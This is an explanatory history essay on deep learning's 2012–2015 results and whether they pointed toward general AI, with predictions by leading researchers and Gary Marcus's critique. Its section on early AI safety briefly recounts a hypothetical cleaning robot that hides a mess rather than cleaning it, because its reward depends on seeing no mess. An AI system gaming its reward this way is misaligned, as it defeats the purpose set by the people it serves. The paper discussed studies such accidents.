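# Was deep learning's 2012–2015 breakthrough a path to general AI?

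## What did deep learning achieve between 2012 and 2015?

Deep learning produces computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These programs are neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units arranged in layers. Training changes the strengths of the connections, called weights. Researchers had worked on neural networks since the 1950s, though the approach was out of favour for much of that time. Between 2012 and 2015, neural networks overtook rival methods at recognising images and speech, and they learned to play video games from the picture on the screen.

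People then began to ask whether the same technique could lead to general AI (AGI), meaning a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can, including tasks nobody built it for. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in November 2012 that deep learning was only a small step in that direction. Several researchers who had developed the technique, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, expected more of it, though they disagreed about how much.

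### How a deep network learns

A network that names the main object in a photograph takes in a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel, and outputs a score for each possible label. It computes these scores through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum $z$ through a simple function, most often $\max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result goes to the next layer.

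Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the labels the network gives to pictures. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review article for *Nature*, describe training as a loop. The computer runs a few labelled pictures through the network and measures the error, which is how far the network's scores are from the right answers. It works out whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with the next few pictures until the average error stops falling. Researchers then measure the network's performance on pictures that were not used in training.

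Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5, the input is 2 and the right answer is 3. The output is 1, and the error, taken as half the squared difference, is 2. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is the difference times the input, $(1 - 3) \times 2 = -4$, so a larger weight would reduce the error. Raising the weight by a tenth of the slope's size, to 0.9, brings the output to 1.8 and the error down to 0.72.

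In a network with many layers, the slope for a weight far from the output is hard to find, because the weight affects the output only through the layers after it. Backpropagation uses the chain rule from calculus to find the slope for every weight in one backward pass. It starts from the error at the output, works out how much each unit in the last layer contributed, uses those figures to do the same for the layer before, and so on back to the input.

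Deep networks were interesting as a route to general AI because their middle layers learn from training which features of an image or a sound matter. In earlier systems, engineers chose those features by hand. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer typically responds to edges, the second to small arrangements of edges, and the third to combinations that match parts of familiar objects. The training procedure isn't specific to images, so in principle researchers could apply it to sound, text or molecules without starting again.

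Backpropagation, the method used to train these networks, was already decades old in 2012. As the historian Hansen Hsu recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025), Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams rediscovered it and published it in 1986, and LeCun soon used it to read handwritten digits. By the late 1990s most of the field had given up on it, partly because researchers believed training would get stuck at settings where no small change helped but the error was still high. This turned out to be a minor problem in large networks. A lack of data and computing power had held the method back.

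### ImageNet

The data came from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled images that Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford completed in 2009. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a yearly contest, begun in 2010, that used about 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 categories for training. Each program made five guesses per test image, and its "top-5 error" was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

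The computing power came from graphics processors, chips made for video games that are also good at the repetitive multiplication that training requires. Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's in Toronto, trained the 2012 entry on two of them in his bedroom at his parents' house. His fellow student Ilya Sutskever, who believed that networks would improve with more data, had persuaded him to do it. The network, later named AlexNet, was a convolutional network with 60 million weights. Convolutional networks apply the same small feature detectors at every position in an image, so they do not have to learn to recognize an edge separately in each part of the image.

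AlexNet won with an error of 16.4%. The usually quoted figure, 15.3%, is for a version trained on extra images. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014), written by the contest's organisers, calls the result a turning point. Later entries support this, since the vast majority of teams used deep convolutional networks in 2013 and almost all did in 2014.

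| Year | Winning top-5 error | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | AlexNet |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Several convolutional networks, averaged |
| 2014 | 6.7% | GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network |
| 2015 | 3.57% | ResNet, up to 152 layers |

The claim that computers now see better than people comes from the 2015 figure in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Russakovsky and colleagues based the human error rate on only one person, who practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. A second person, who practised on only 100, got 12.0% wrong. Much of the human error came from the test's categories, which included more than 120 breeds of dog, and from people forgetting that a category existed. GoogLeNet had trouble instead with small or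 thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings, statues or toys of the thing in question. The people made no errors on small objects or abstract depictions. So by 2015 networks had passed a practised person at sorting photographs into these 1,000 categories, which is a real achievement but a good deal less than human vision. The organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, when the winning error had reached 2.25%.

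### Speech, molecules and video games

Deep learning's success beyond image recognition was the main reason to talk about general AI. *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012), which the New York Times published online on 23 November 2012 and on its front page the next day, reported results from several fields. Microsoft's head of research, Richard Rashid, had given a lecture in Tianjin while a program transcribed his English, translated it into Chinese and spoke the translation in an imitation of his voice. The speech recogniser made 30% fewer errors than earlier ones, getting one word in seven or eight wrong instead of one in four or five. Rashid called this the most dramatic change in accuracy since 1979, but said the system was still far from perfect. Android phones were already running similar neural networks.

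The Times also reported that a team of Hinton's students had won a contest, sponsored by the drug company Merck, to identify molecules likely to work as drugs. The students entered at the last minute and built no knowledge of how molecules bind to their targets into the software. The data set was also small by the standards of neural networks. This win is arguably stronger evidence that the method was general than another one-point drop in ImageNet error would be. The article also described the field's past misplaced enthusiasm, including a belief in the 1960s that workable AI was ten years off.

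All these systems learned from labelled answers. The London company DeepMind tried something closer to how an animal learns, training by reward, which researchers call reinforcement learning. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, gave a network the screen of an Atari 2600 console, the list of possible joystick actions and the score. For each action $a$ on a screen $s$, the network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future score from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards, with later points counting for a little less. After a move brings $r$ points and a new screen $s'$, the program compares its estimate with

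$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that discounts later points. The error is the gap between the two, and training then proceeds by backpropagation as before.

Earlier attempts to combine neural networks with reinforcement learning tended to be unstable, because consecutive game screens are nearly alike and the training targets shift whenever the network changes. DeepMind's team stored past moves and trained on random samples of them, and they computed the targets with an older copy of the network, updated only occasionally. Performance fell sharply when they removed these measures.

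With the same design and settings throughout, the program beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games. On 29 it reached the paper's threshold for human level, which was more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, with random play counted as zero. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it. It failed almost completely at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires planning long sequences of moves, and did nearly as badly at Frostbite, a game critics later discussed. DeepMind used the same learning procedure for all 49 games but trained a separate network from scratch for each, so no single network could play them all.

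### Three meanings of "a path to general AI"

Whether these results put the field on a path to general AI depends on what the phrase means, and people in the debate often meant different things by it:

- The same methods, made bigger and given more data and computing power, would be enough.
- Deep learning would be the main part of a general AI, but getting there needed new ideas as well.
- Deep learning was a dead end, however useful, and something else would have to replace it.

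The results of 2012 to 2015 gave some support to the view that size would be enough. AlexNet was largely an old method with more data and faster chips, and Hinton told the Times that the approach "scales beautifully". But progress after 2012 also came from changes in design. Very deep networks are hard to train, and Kaiming He and colleagues reached 152 layers only after redesigning the layers so that each group learns a correction to its input instead of a whole new output. The Atari player needed its stored moves and an older copy of its network. If these changes count as new ideas, the record up to 2015 fits best with the view that deep learning was the main part of general AI but more invention was needed, while if they count as engineering, it fits fairly well with scaling alone. There is no agreed line between the two, and some of the later argument depends on where people draw it.

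These results were also consistent with deep learning never leading to general AI. Every task had a clear score and either many examples or unlimited practice, while most intellectual work has neither a clear score nor such a supply of examples or practice. Someone could accept every number above and still think that deep learning could recognise patterns but would never reason.

### Who acted on the belief that the method was general

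DeepMind's aim from its founding in 2010 was general AI. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had forecast AGI with a most likely year of 2025 and a mean of 2028, and expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years (quoted in Shakirov (2016), *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*). The Atari paper, whose authors include Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis, describes a single algorithm for a wide range of tasks as "a central goal of general artificial intelligence", citing a 2007 article by Legg and Marcus Hutter that defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, 49 different games are a sensible, if small, first test. In the Google blog post *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) presented the program as the first demonstration of a general-purpose learning agent of its kind. They also had products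 in mind, such as a Google app that could plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

The large technology companies had more mixed motives. Google started a neural network group, Google Brain, in 2011. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes its founding idea as the hope that networks which learn by trial and error, as toddlers do, might develop something like human flexibility. In practice, the group spent much of its effort on speech recognition, images and, later, translation. In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, the company of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, which amounted to hiring the three people who had just won ImageNet. Google seems to have done this mainly to improve its products, such as image search and voice recognition on phones.

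DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, is harder to explain that way. It had no established consumer product, and its best-known work was a program that played games from the 1970s and 1980s. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, distinguished current uses of AI from AGI when he had the chance, but Lewis-Kraus reports that he thought the company's future depended on something like AGI. DeepMind seems the clearest case of spending on general AI among the purchases and new laboratories at established companies in these years.

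Facebook opened an AI laboratory under LeCun at the end of 2013, and the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had helped to start Google Brain, in 2014. Both companies had immediate uses for deep learning in sorting images, recognising speech and ranking results. Ng's case shows that betting on deep learning did not require betting on general AI, since he was building one of the world's larger deep learning groups while he thought dangerous AI was perhaps hundreds of years away. Companies competed intensely for researchers. Mark Zuckerberg telephoned graduate students himself, and some starting salaries reached seven figures. In *Springtime for AI*, published in Scientific American in 2016, Bengio mentions that by some counts most professors with expertise in deep learning had left for industry. That spending is good evidence that deep learning was useful but weak evidence about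 general AI, because better speech recognition and photo search would have justified much of it.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and, unlike the companies investing in deep learning, had no product to improve. Sutskever left Google to lead its research, and its founders wrote about human-level AI and who would benefit from it.

### How the early AI safety community read the results

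A small group of researchers and writers were worried about the dangers of general AI well before AlexNet, and most of them did not expect it to come from neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2008 that sharing one feature with the brain is no reason to expect a program to share its intelligence. He added that neural networks had gone about thirty years without producing real AI, though he said this alone proved little. He was at least as dismissive of the traditional approach based on logic. Another objection to neural networks was that they are unsafe, because nobody can see how they reach their decisions, which makes them a poor basis for a machine whose goals have to be exactly right. This objection applies even if the networks work, and their success made it more pressing. By 2023 Yudkowsky guessed that AI smarter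 than humanity was zero to two large breakthroughs away.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought worries about advanced AI to a wide public, hardly depends on deep learning. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that a machine much more intelligent than people, however it was built, could pursue almost any goal and could do great harm if that goal was badly chosen. This generality meant the argument would still apply if techniques changed, but it gave researchers little to try out on the systems they had.

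Others extrapolated from the new results. Shakirov, whose review was meant to show that the risks of AI were not remote, noted that networks had gone from AlexNet to better-than-human scores on ImageNet in less than three years, and thought it reasonable to expect human-level reasoning after a similar interval. Three years later, no network reasoned at that level. Shakirov had treated a score on one image-classification task as a measure of vision as a whole, and had assumed that the same methods would produce reasoning just as quickly.

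*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, took a more practical approach and examined how existing kinds of learning systems could cause accidents. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody had penalised that, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because its reward depended on seeing no mess. The paper also covered how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, how to let it explore without doing damage, and how to keep it reliable in conditions unlike those of its training. A reader could take these problems seriously without believing that deep learning led to general AI.

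Later in 2016 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, made the connection explicit in an essay on what he called prosaic AI alignment. He argued that people might build AGI with roughly the methods they already had, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He did not claim this was certain, and he knew that many researchers thought it unlikely. He wanted to prepare for it because nobody knew how to make such a system safe, and building one would not necessarily teach them how. Researchers could also start on this safety work at once because they already had the methods, whereas work on an AGI that depended on a future discovery would have to wait for that discovery.

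## What did its leading researchers predict, and were they right?

Christiano wanted to prepare for the possibility that deep learning could lead to general AI. The researchers who had made deep learning work disagreed about how likely this was, and several were more cautious than the headlines suggested. Most of their predictions were specific enough to check.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton was the most confident about what networks would do next. In Markoff's 2012 report for the Times, he said that the approach "scales beautifully" and that "you just need to keep making it bigger and faster" to improve it. He predicted steady improvement without mentioning general AI, and the prediction has held up well. In a recorded lecture, *Prof. Hinton Explains AI & Machine Learning* (2018), he recalled that he had expected backpropagation to succeed in the 1980s, before computers and data sets were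 big enough.

Hinton did not think size was everything, though. KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* includes his 2014 answers to questions on Reddit, where he said the long-term future of machine learning was quite likely to be something most researchers found "utterly ridiculous". He also said he would be disappointed if, in five years, nothing could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened. At the end of 2019, the best systems could only write a sentence or so about each short clip. In February 2024, Google showed its Gemini 1.5 following the plot of a 44-minute silent film, so Hinton was right that this would happen, but it took about four years longer than he had hoped.

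In May 2015, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would have common sense within a decade, according to the Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015), though the ten-year timeframe is the newspaper's paraphrase. He said Google was working on "thought vectors", which represent thoughts as lists of numbers.

The idea began with single words. A network learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each word by adjusting the numbers until they help with a task such as predicting neighbouring words. Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors, and the differences between vectors can carry meaning too. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with Paris at (5, 4), France at (5, 1), Italy at (2, 1) and Rome at (2, 4). Then

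$$\text{Paris} - \text{France} + \text{Italy} = (5,4) - (5,1) + (2,1) = (2,4) = \text{Rome}$$

Subtracting France from Paris leaves (0, 3), which here means something like "capital of", and adding that to Italy gives Rome. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning, and the sum is only close to Rome. The result is also a bit less impressive than it sounds because researchers usually exclude the three words in the question when they look for the nearest vector. Otherwise, one of those words is often the nearest.

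A thought vector does the same for a whole sentence. In Google's translation experiments, one network processed an English sentence word by word, and its internal state after the last word was the thought vector. A second network produced a French sentence from that vector. Hinton said in his lecture that even he had found this a bit crazy and overambitious.

By May 2025 the broad prediction had largely come true. People chatted with large language models for fun, as Hinton had expected, and some grew attached to them. The models could answer most everyday questions about how the world works, though they made some odd mistakes. Hinton was half right about the mechanism. Language models do turn text into vectors, but a single vector loses too much of the detail in a long sentence. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio introduced attention, in which the network keeps a vector for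 every word and computes how much weight to give each one.

Even so, Hinton did not think general AI was close at the time. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but that he no longer thought so.

His best-known wrong prediction was about radiologists. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training them because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. He added, "It might be 10 years", according to The New Republic. The number of radiologists in the United States has gone up. A Yale study counted 34,328 in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a 12% rise that barely outpaced population growth, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists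 were obsolete*, gives an economist's estimate of about 10% growth over the last ten years, an average salary of $571,000 in 2025 and 7,469 open positions in May 2026.

Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly. In an email to the New York Times for its 2025 feature *A.I. Was Coming for Radiologists’ Jobs. So Far, They’re Just More Efficient*, he wrote that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That narrower claim now has decent evidence behind it. 澎湃新闻's Chinese news report *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) describes a test of RADAR, a model that Alibaba and a university hospital built to find 146 conditions in abdominal CT scans. On scans from 300 patients, RADAR did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists. The other three, all senior, did slightly better than RADAR. In practice doctors also use a patient's history and laboratory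 results, but on this one difficult kind of scan, software outperformed most of the radiologists tested just within Hinton's outer limit of ten years.

He wrongly inferred what would happen to the job from what would happen to one of its tasks. Radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, and some carry out procedures. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the US, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Caseloads also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

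### Jürgen Schmidhuber

Schmidhuber, who ran a laboratory in Switzerland, expected recurrent networks to become the general form of the technology. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and feeds its own previous state back in:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new item, $h_t$ is the network's state after processing it, $W$ and $U$ are weights, and $f$ is a simple function. The feedback lets the network run loops, as an ordinary program does. Schmidhuber called such networks "general computers" whose program is their weights. His group had developed the most widely used kind, long short-term memory (LSTM), which can retain information over thousands of steps.

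In March 2015, Juergen Schmidhuber said that large networks had about a billion connections and would soon have a trillion at the same price, and that many tasks in language, speech and video would "perhaps soon become trivial" (FastML, *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*). Networks reached that size within six years, when Google trained one with 1.6 trillion weights in early 2021, though it used only a small share of them for any one word. But the price did not stay the same, and companies now spend far more on their largest training runs than anyone did in 2015. "Trivial" is too strong for video, but it is close to right for translation, transcription and summaries, which were research problems when he made the forecast.

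The architecture was different. Nearly all leading language models descend from the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer drops the feedback and relies on attention. For each word $i$ it computes

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a vector for word $j$ and the weights $a_{ij}$, which add up to 1, depend on how relevant word $j$ is to word $i$. A recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next. A transformer can process every word of a training passage at once, which suits graphics processors and makes very large networks practical. Schmidhuber's picture was not entirely wrong, because a transformer that writes text takes in each word it has produced before choosing the next, and some recent models mix in recurrent layers. But his favoured design lost its lead just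 as networks grew to the sizes he had forecast.

In 2015 Jürgen Schmidhuber complained that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, in their *Nature* review, heavily cited their own circle and failed to credit earlier inventors such as Alexey Ivakhnenko, who published a working method for training deep networks in 1965.

Schmidhuber told InfoQ in March 2016 (*Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*) that building an AI smarter than himself would take "more than plain deep learning" and would need algorithms that improve the way they learn. He expected AI as smart as a little animal "within not so many years" and human-level AI a few years or decades after that. The order looks wrong so far, because AI now does a good deal of professional work, but no robot has the all-round competence of a small mammal.

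### Yann LeCun

LeCun was more guarded about how far AI would go. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), he said that a new technique feels like a highway, but researchers are driving in thick fog and may be in a car park with a brick wall at the far end. He said this had happened to several earlier waves of AI, including neural networks, and might happen to deep learning. He did expect machines to rival human intelligence eventually. He also said that a curve that will later flatten can look exponential at first.

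LeCun's technical forecasts from 2014 were good. In FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, from May of that year, he said that end-to-end learning was "bound to happen" for language. He meant that one network would learn the whole task, instead of engineers building separate parts for grammar, meaning and so on. This had mostly happened by about 2019. He also said everyone agreed that the future was in unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, although few thought they had a good method. This prediction went against the evidence at the time, because the recent successes in images and speech had all used labelled examples.

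Large language models are the clearest confirmation of that bet. Their developers first train them to predict the next word in huge amounts of ordinary text, which nobody has to label because the text itself contains the right answers. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton also predicted in their *Nature* review that unsupervised learning would become far more important in the longer term. They called for new methods to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". Language models come close to that description, since they turn input words into output words almost entirely through arithmetic on vectors.

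LeCun, however, does not think that language models are the route to human-level AI. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers them a dead end. He has left Meta, Facebook's parent company, and his new company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in the physical world and what an action would change. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do very well at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He said that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that drives itself everywhere.

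In November he repeated, in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. In earlier talks he supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

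That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The comparison seems less convincing given that one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next and that children born blind also grow up intelligent. Leading models now train on images and sound as well as text, so the claim about text alone does not quite apply to them. LeCun's point about robots and cars is harder to answer. His alternative is also a neural network that learns from unlabelled data, so he still favours deep learning, but used in a different way.

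### Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng

Bengio thought people were "grossly overestimating" progress. When Knight asked him in January 2016 what remained unsolved (*Will Machines Eliminate Us?*), Bengio said a machine would understand language when it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it roughly as a person would, and that "we are still far from that". Two years later, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba matched the human score on a Stanford test of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer was always a phrase copied from the paragraph, so this fell short of "any question". By 2023 the best language models met his description reasonably well. That was sooner than "still far" suggests, though he gave no date.

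He also said that reaching AI would mean joining deep learning to "reasoning and logic", but he did not explain whether the logic would run as separate rules beside a network or be something the network learned. The *Nature* review he had co-written eight months earlier favoured the second. *Creating Human-Level AI* (Bengio, 2017), a set of conference slides that includes the heading "still far away", lists some of what was missing, including unsupervised learning, the discovery of causes, an understanding of language and enough computing power for models large enough to hold human-level knowledge. Bengio, one of the more cautious researchers, therefore also thought that networks needed to be much bigger.

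In written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, Bengio said that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades.

Ng expected a much longer wait. In 2015 he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He was assuming that very capable AI was a long way off, which now looks wrong, whether or not such AI is dangerous. In the *Harvard Business Review* in November 2016, he gave managers the well-known rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. This was good advice for 2016, when most AI products sorted images, recognised speech or filtered messages. Some people took it as a limit on what AI could do, but that limit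 held for only a few years, and language models now write programs that would take a person hours.

### What the wider field expected

These five were unusually prominent, so surveys give a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups, including participants at conferences on general AI and highly cited AI researchers, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. About 40% of respondents picked neural networks as one of the approaches that might contribute most, and 48% picked cognitive science, so even people who expected general AI did not see deep learning as the obvious route.

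In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The survey's milestone was much stricter, and the 352 respondents gave it a 50% chance of being reached by around 2061. The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at prediction.

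| Survey | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Does most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | About 2061 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), assuming it comes this century |

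The three dates do not form a trend, because the questions differ so much. Müller and Bostrom's question is the closest to what most people mean by general AI. Wording matters a lot even within one survey. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines able to do every *task*, the median forecast was 45 years away, but when they asked about every *occupation*, it was about 120, although the two amount to nearly the same thing. I would put little weight on any single year. Forecasts of particular tasks are easier to judge, and at least one was too late. The surveyed researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay in about 2026, and language models could do this by 2023.

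### Was bigger enough?

The best evidence for Hinton's 2012 remark came in 2020. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and measured the loss $L$, which says how badly a model predicts the next word. When they chose the model size well for the amount of computing $C$ used in training, they found

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

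Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. This held over many orders of magnitude, and the exact shape of the network made little difference. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights as its predecessor, GPT-2, and almost the same design. It could translate or do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its input, though nobody had trained it specifically for either.

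The same paper contains evidence that progress after 2015 came partly from a new design, the transformer, and not only from scaling up existing methods. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks Schmidhuber favoured. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but they did worse on later words because they made poorer use of the earlier text.

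In December 2026, Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing the training used. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, since researchers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

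Size did matter. A training run of a little under $10^{26}$ operations is more than a hundred million times as large as AlexNet's. But the strict claim that the methods of 2015 needed only more data and computing power looks false, because developers also added transformers, training on unlabelled text and, later, reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems. A weaker version of the claim is defensible, since all of these methods still use neural networks that learn by backpropagation.

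### How general the systems are now

DeepMind's Atari player needed a separate network for each game. In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced a much broader test, the Remote Labor Index. It tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

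When the index began, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One model can now do acceptable work in many professions without being built for each one, which no system in 2015 came close to doing. But it still fails on more than half of the projects, and the index excludes jobs that require working with a client or a team.

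## What did Gary Marcus say was missing, and has it been supplied?

In a New Yorker essay published on 25 November 2012, two days after Markoff's report for the Times appeared online, Gary Marcus doubted that deep learning alone would lead to machines this general. He thought it was important and immediately useful, but only part of what an intelligent machine would need. He repeated the essay's best-known line in *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, a set of slides from 2023, saying that deep learning is a better ladder, but "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon".

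In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), Marcus quotes the passage that contains his main claims:

- Deep learning had no way to represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms.
- It would probably have trouble acquiring abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to".
- It had no obvious way to make logical inferences.
- It was a long way from integrating abstract knowledge, such as what objects are for and how people use them.
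- The most powerful AI systems used it as one element among many, alongside methods such as deductive reasoning and Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in.

These are mostly claims about deep learning as it stood in 2012, and they don't rule out adding the missing abilities later. Elsewhere, Marcus developed the stronger claim that general AI needs built-in machinery for symbol manipulation, which means reasoning by applying explicit rules to symbols and variables, as algebra and ordinary programs do.

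The computer scientist Pedro Domingos also thought neural networks were insufficient. His book *The Master Algorithm* (2015) describes five schools of machine learning. Symbolists work back from examples to rules, connectionists train neural networks, evolutionaries evolve programs, Bayesians update probabilities, and analogisers compare new cases with remembered ones. Domingos argued that each school had solved one important problem and that a general learner would have to solve all five. He was looking for a single learning algorithm, though, while Marcus cared more about what is built into a system before it learns.

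### The network that would not copy a 1

Marcus based his doubts on experiments he ran in 1997 and published the following year. As he recounts in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. The networks learned their training examples and copied some new even numbers correctly. They failed on every odd number. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives examples with four digits:

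| Input | Network's answer | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 | Seen in training |
| 0110 | 0110 | New, but even |
| 1111 | 1110 | New and odd |

The cause is the training rule, because the slope for a weight is proportional to the input it carries. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so the slope for its weights was always zero and training never changed them. The last output unit has its own weights and learned only to output 0, so what the network learned about copying the first three digits did not help with the fourth. Adding units and layers made no difference. A rule such as "output = input" avoids this problem because it applies to any number, including those it has never been used on.

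One could argue that the network made no mistake, because "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits the training examples just as well as "copy everything". To choose between the rules, a learner needs some preference beyond the examples. Marcus argues that people have a preference for the simple general rule that these networks lack. In 1999 he and his colleagues reported that seven-month-old babies could pick up a pattern such as "la ta ta" from about two minutes of listening and recognise it in entirely new syllables.

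The result applies to fully connected networks, in which every connection has its own weight. Marcus accepts that convolutional networks, which share their weights across positions, solve the problem for objects that move around an image. Transformers also use the same weights for every word, and attention can copy an item from one place to another, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about today's language models. Marcus thought it illustrated a wider weakness at extrapolation, or answering correctly on cases unlike those in training.

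He linked many of the ten complaints in his 2018 paper to that weakness. Some were that networks needed a great many examples and transferred little of what they learned to slightly different tasks. Others were that networks had no natural way to handle causes, prior knowledge or sentence structure, so they might miss the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary". The rest were mostly practical. Networks were hard to inspect, easy to fool and unreliable when the world changed. Marcus still wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many".

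Tom Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning, replied that nobody had proved any formal limits on deep learning. LeCun agreed that something was missing but said deep learning "will be part of the solution" (The Next Web, *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter*, 2018). Marcus also believed this, so the two men were closer than their tone suggested, though they disagreed about where the rest of the solution would come from.

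### Built in or learned?

LeCun and Marcus had debated that question at New York University in October 2017. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes thinking as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Algorithms $a$, ways of representing things $r$, and knowledge $k$ are built in, and $e$ is experience. Marcus proposed ten things that might be built in, including objects, causality, operations over variables and a sense that things persist through time and space. LeCun said none of them had to be innate.

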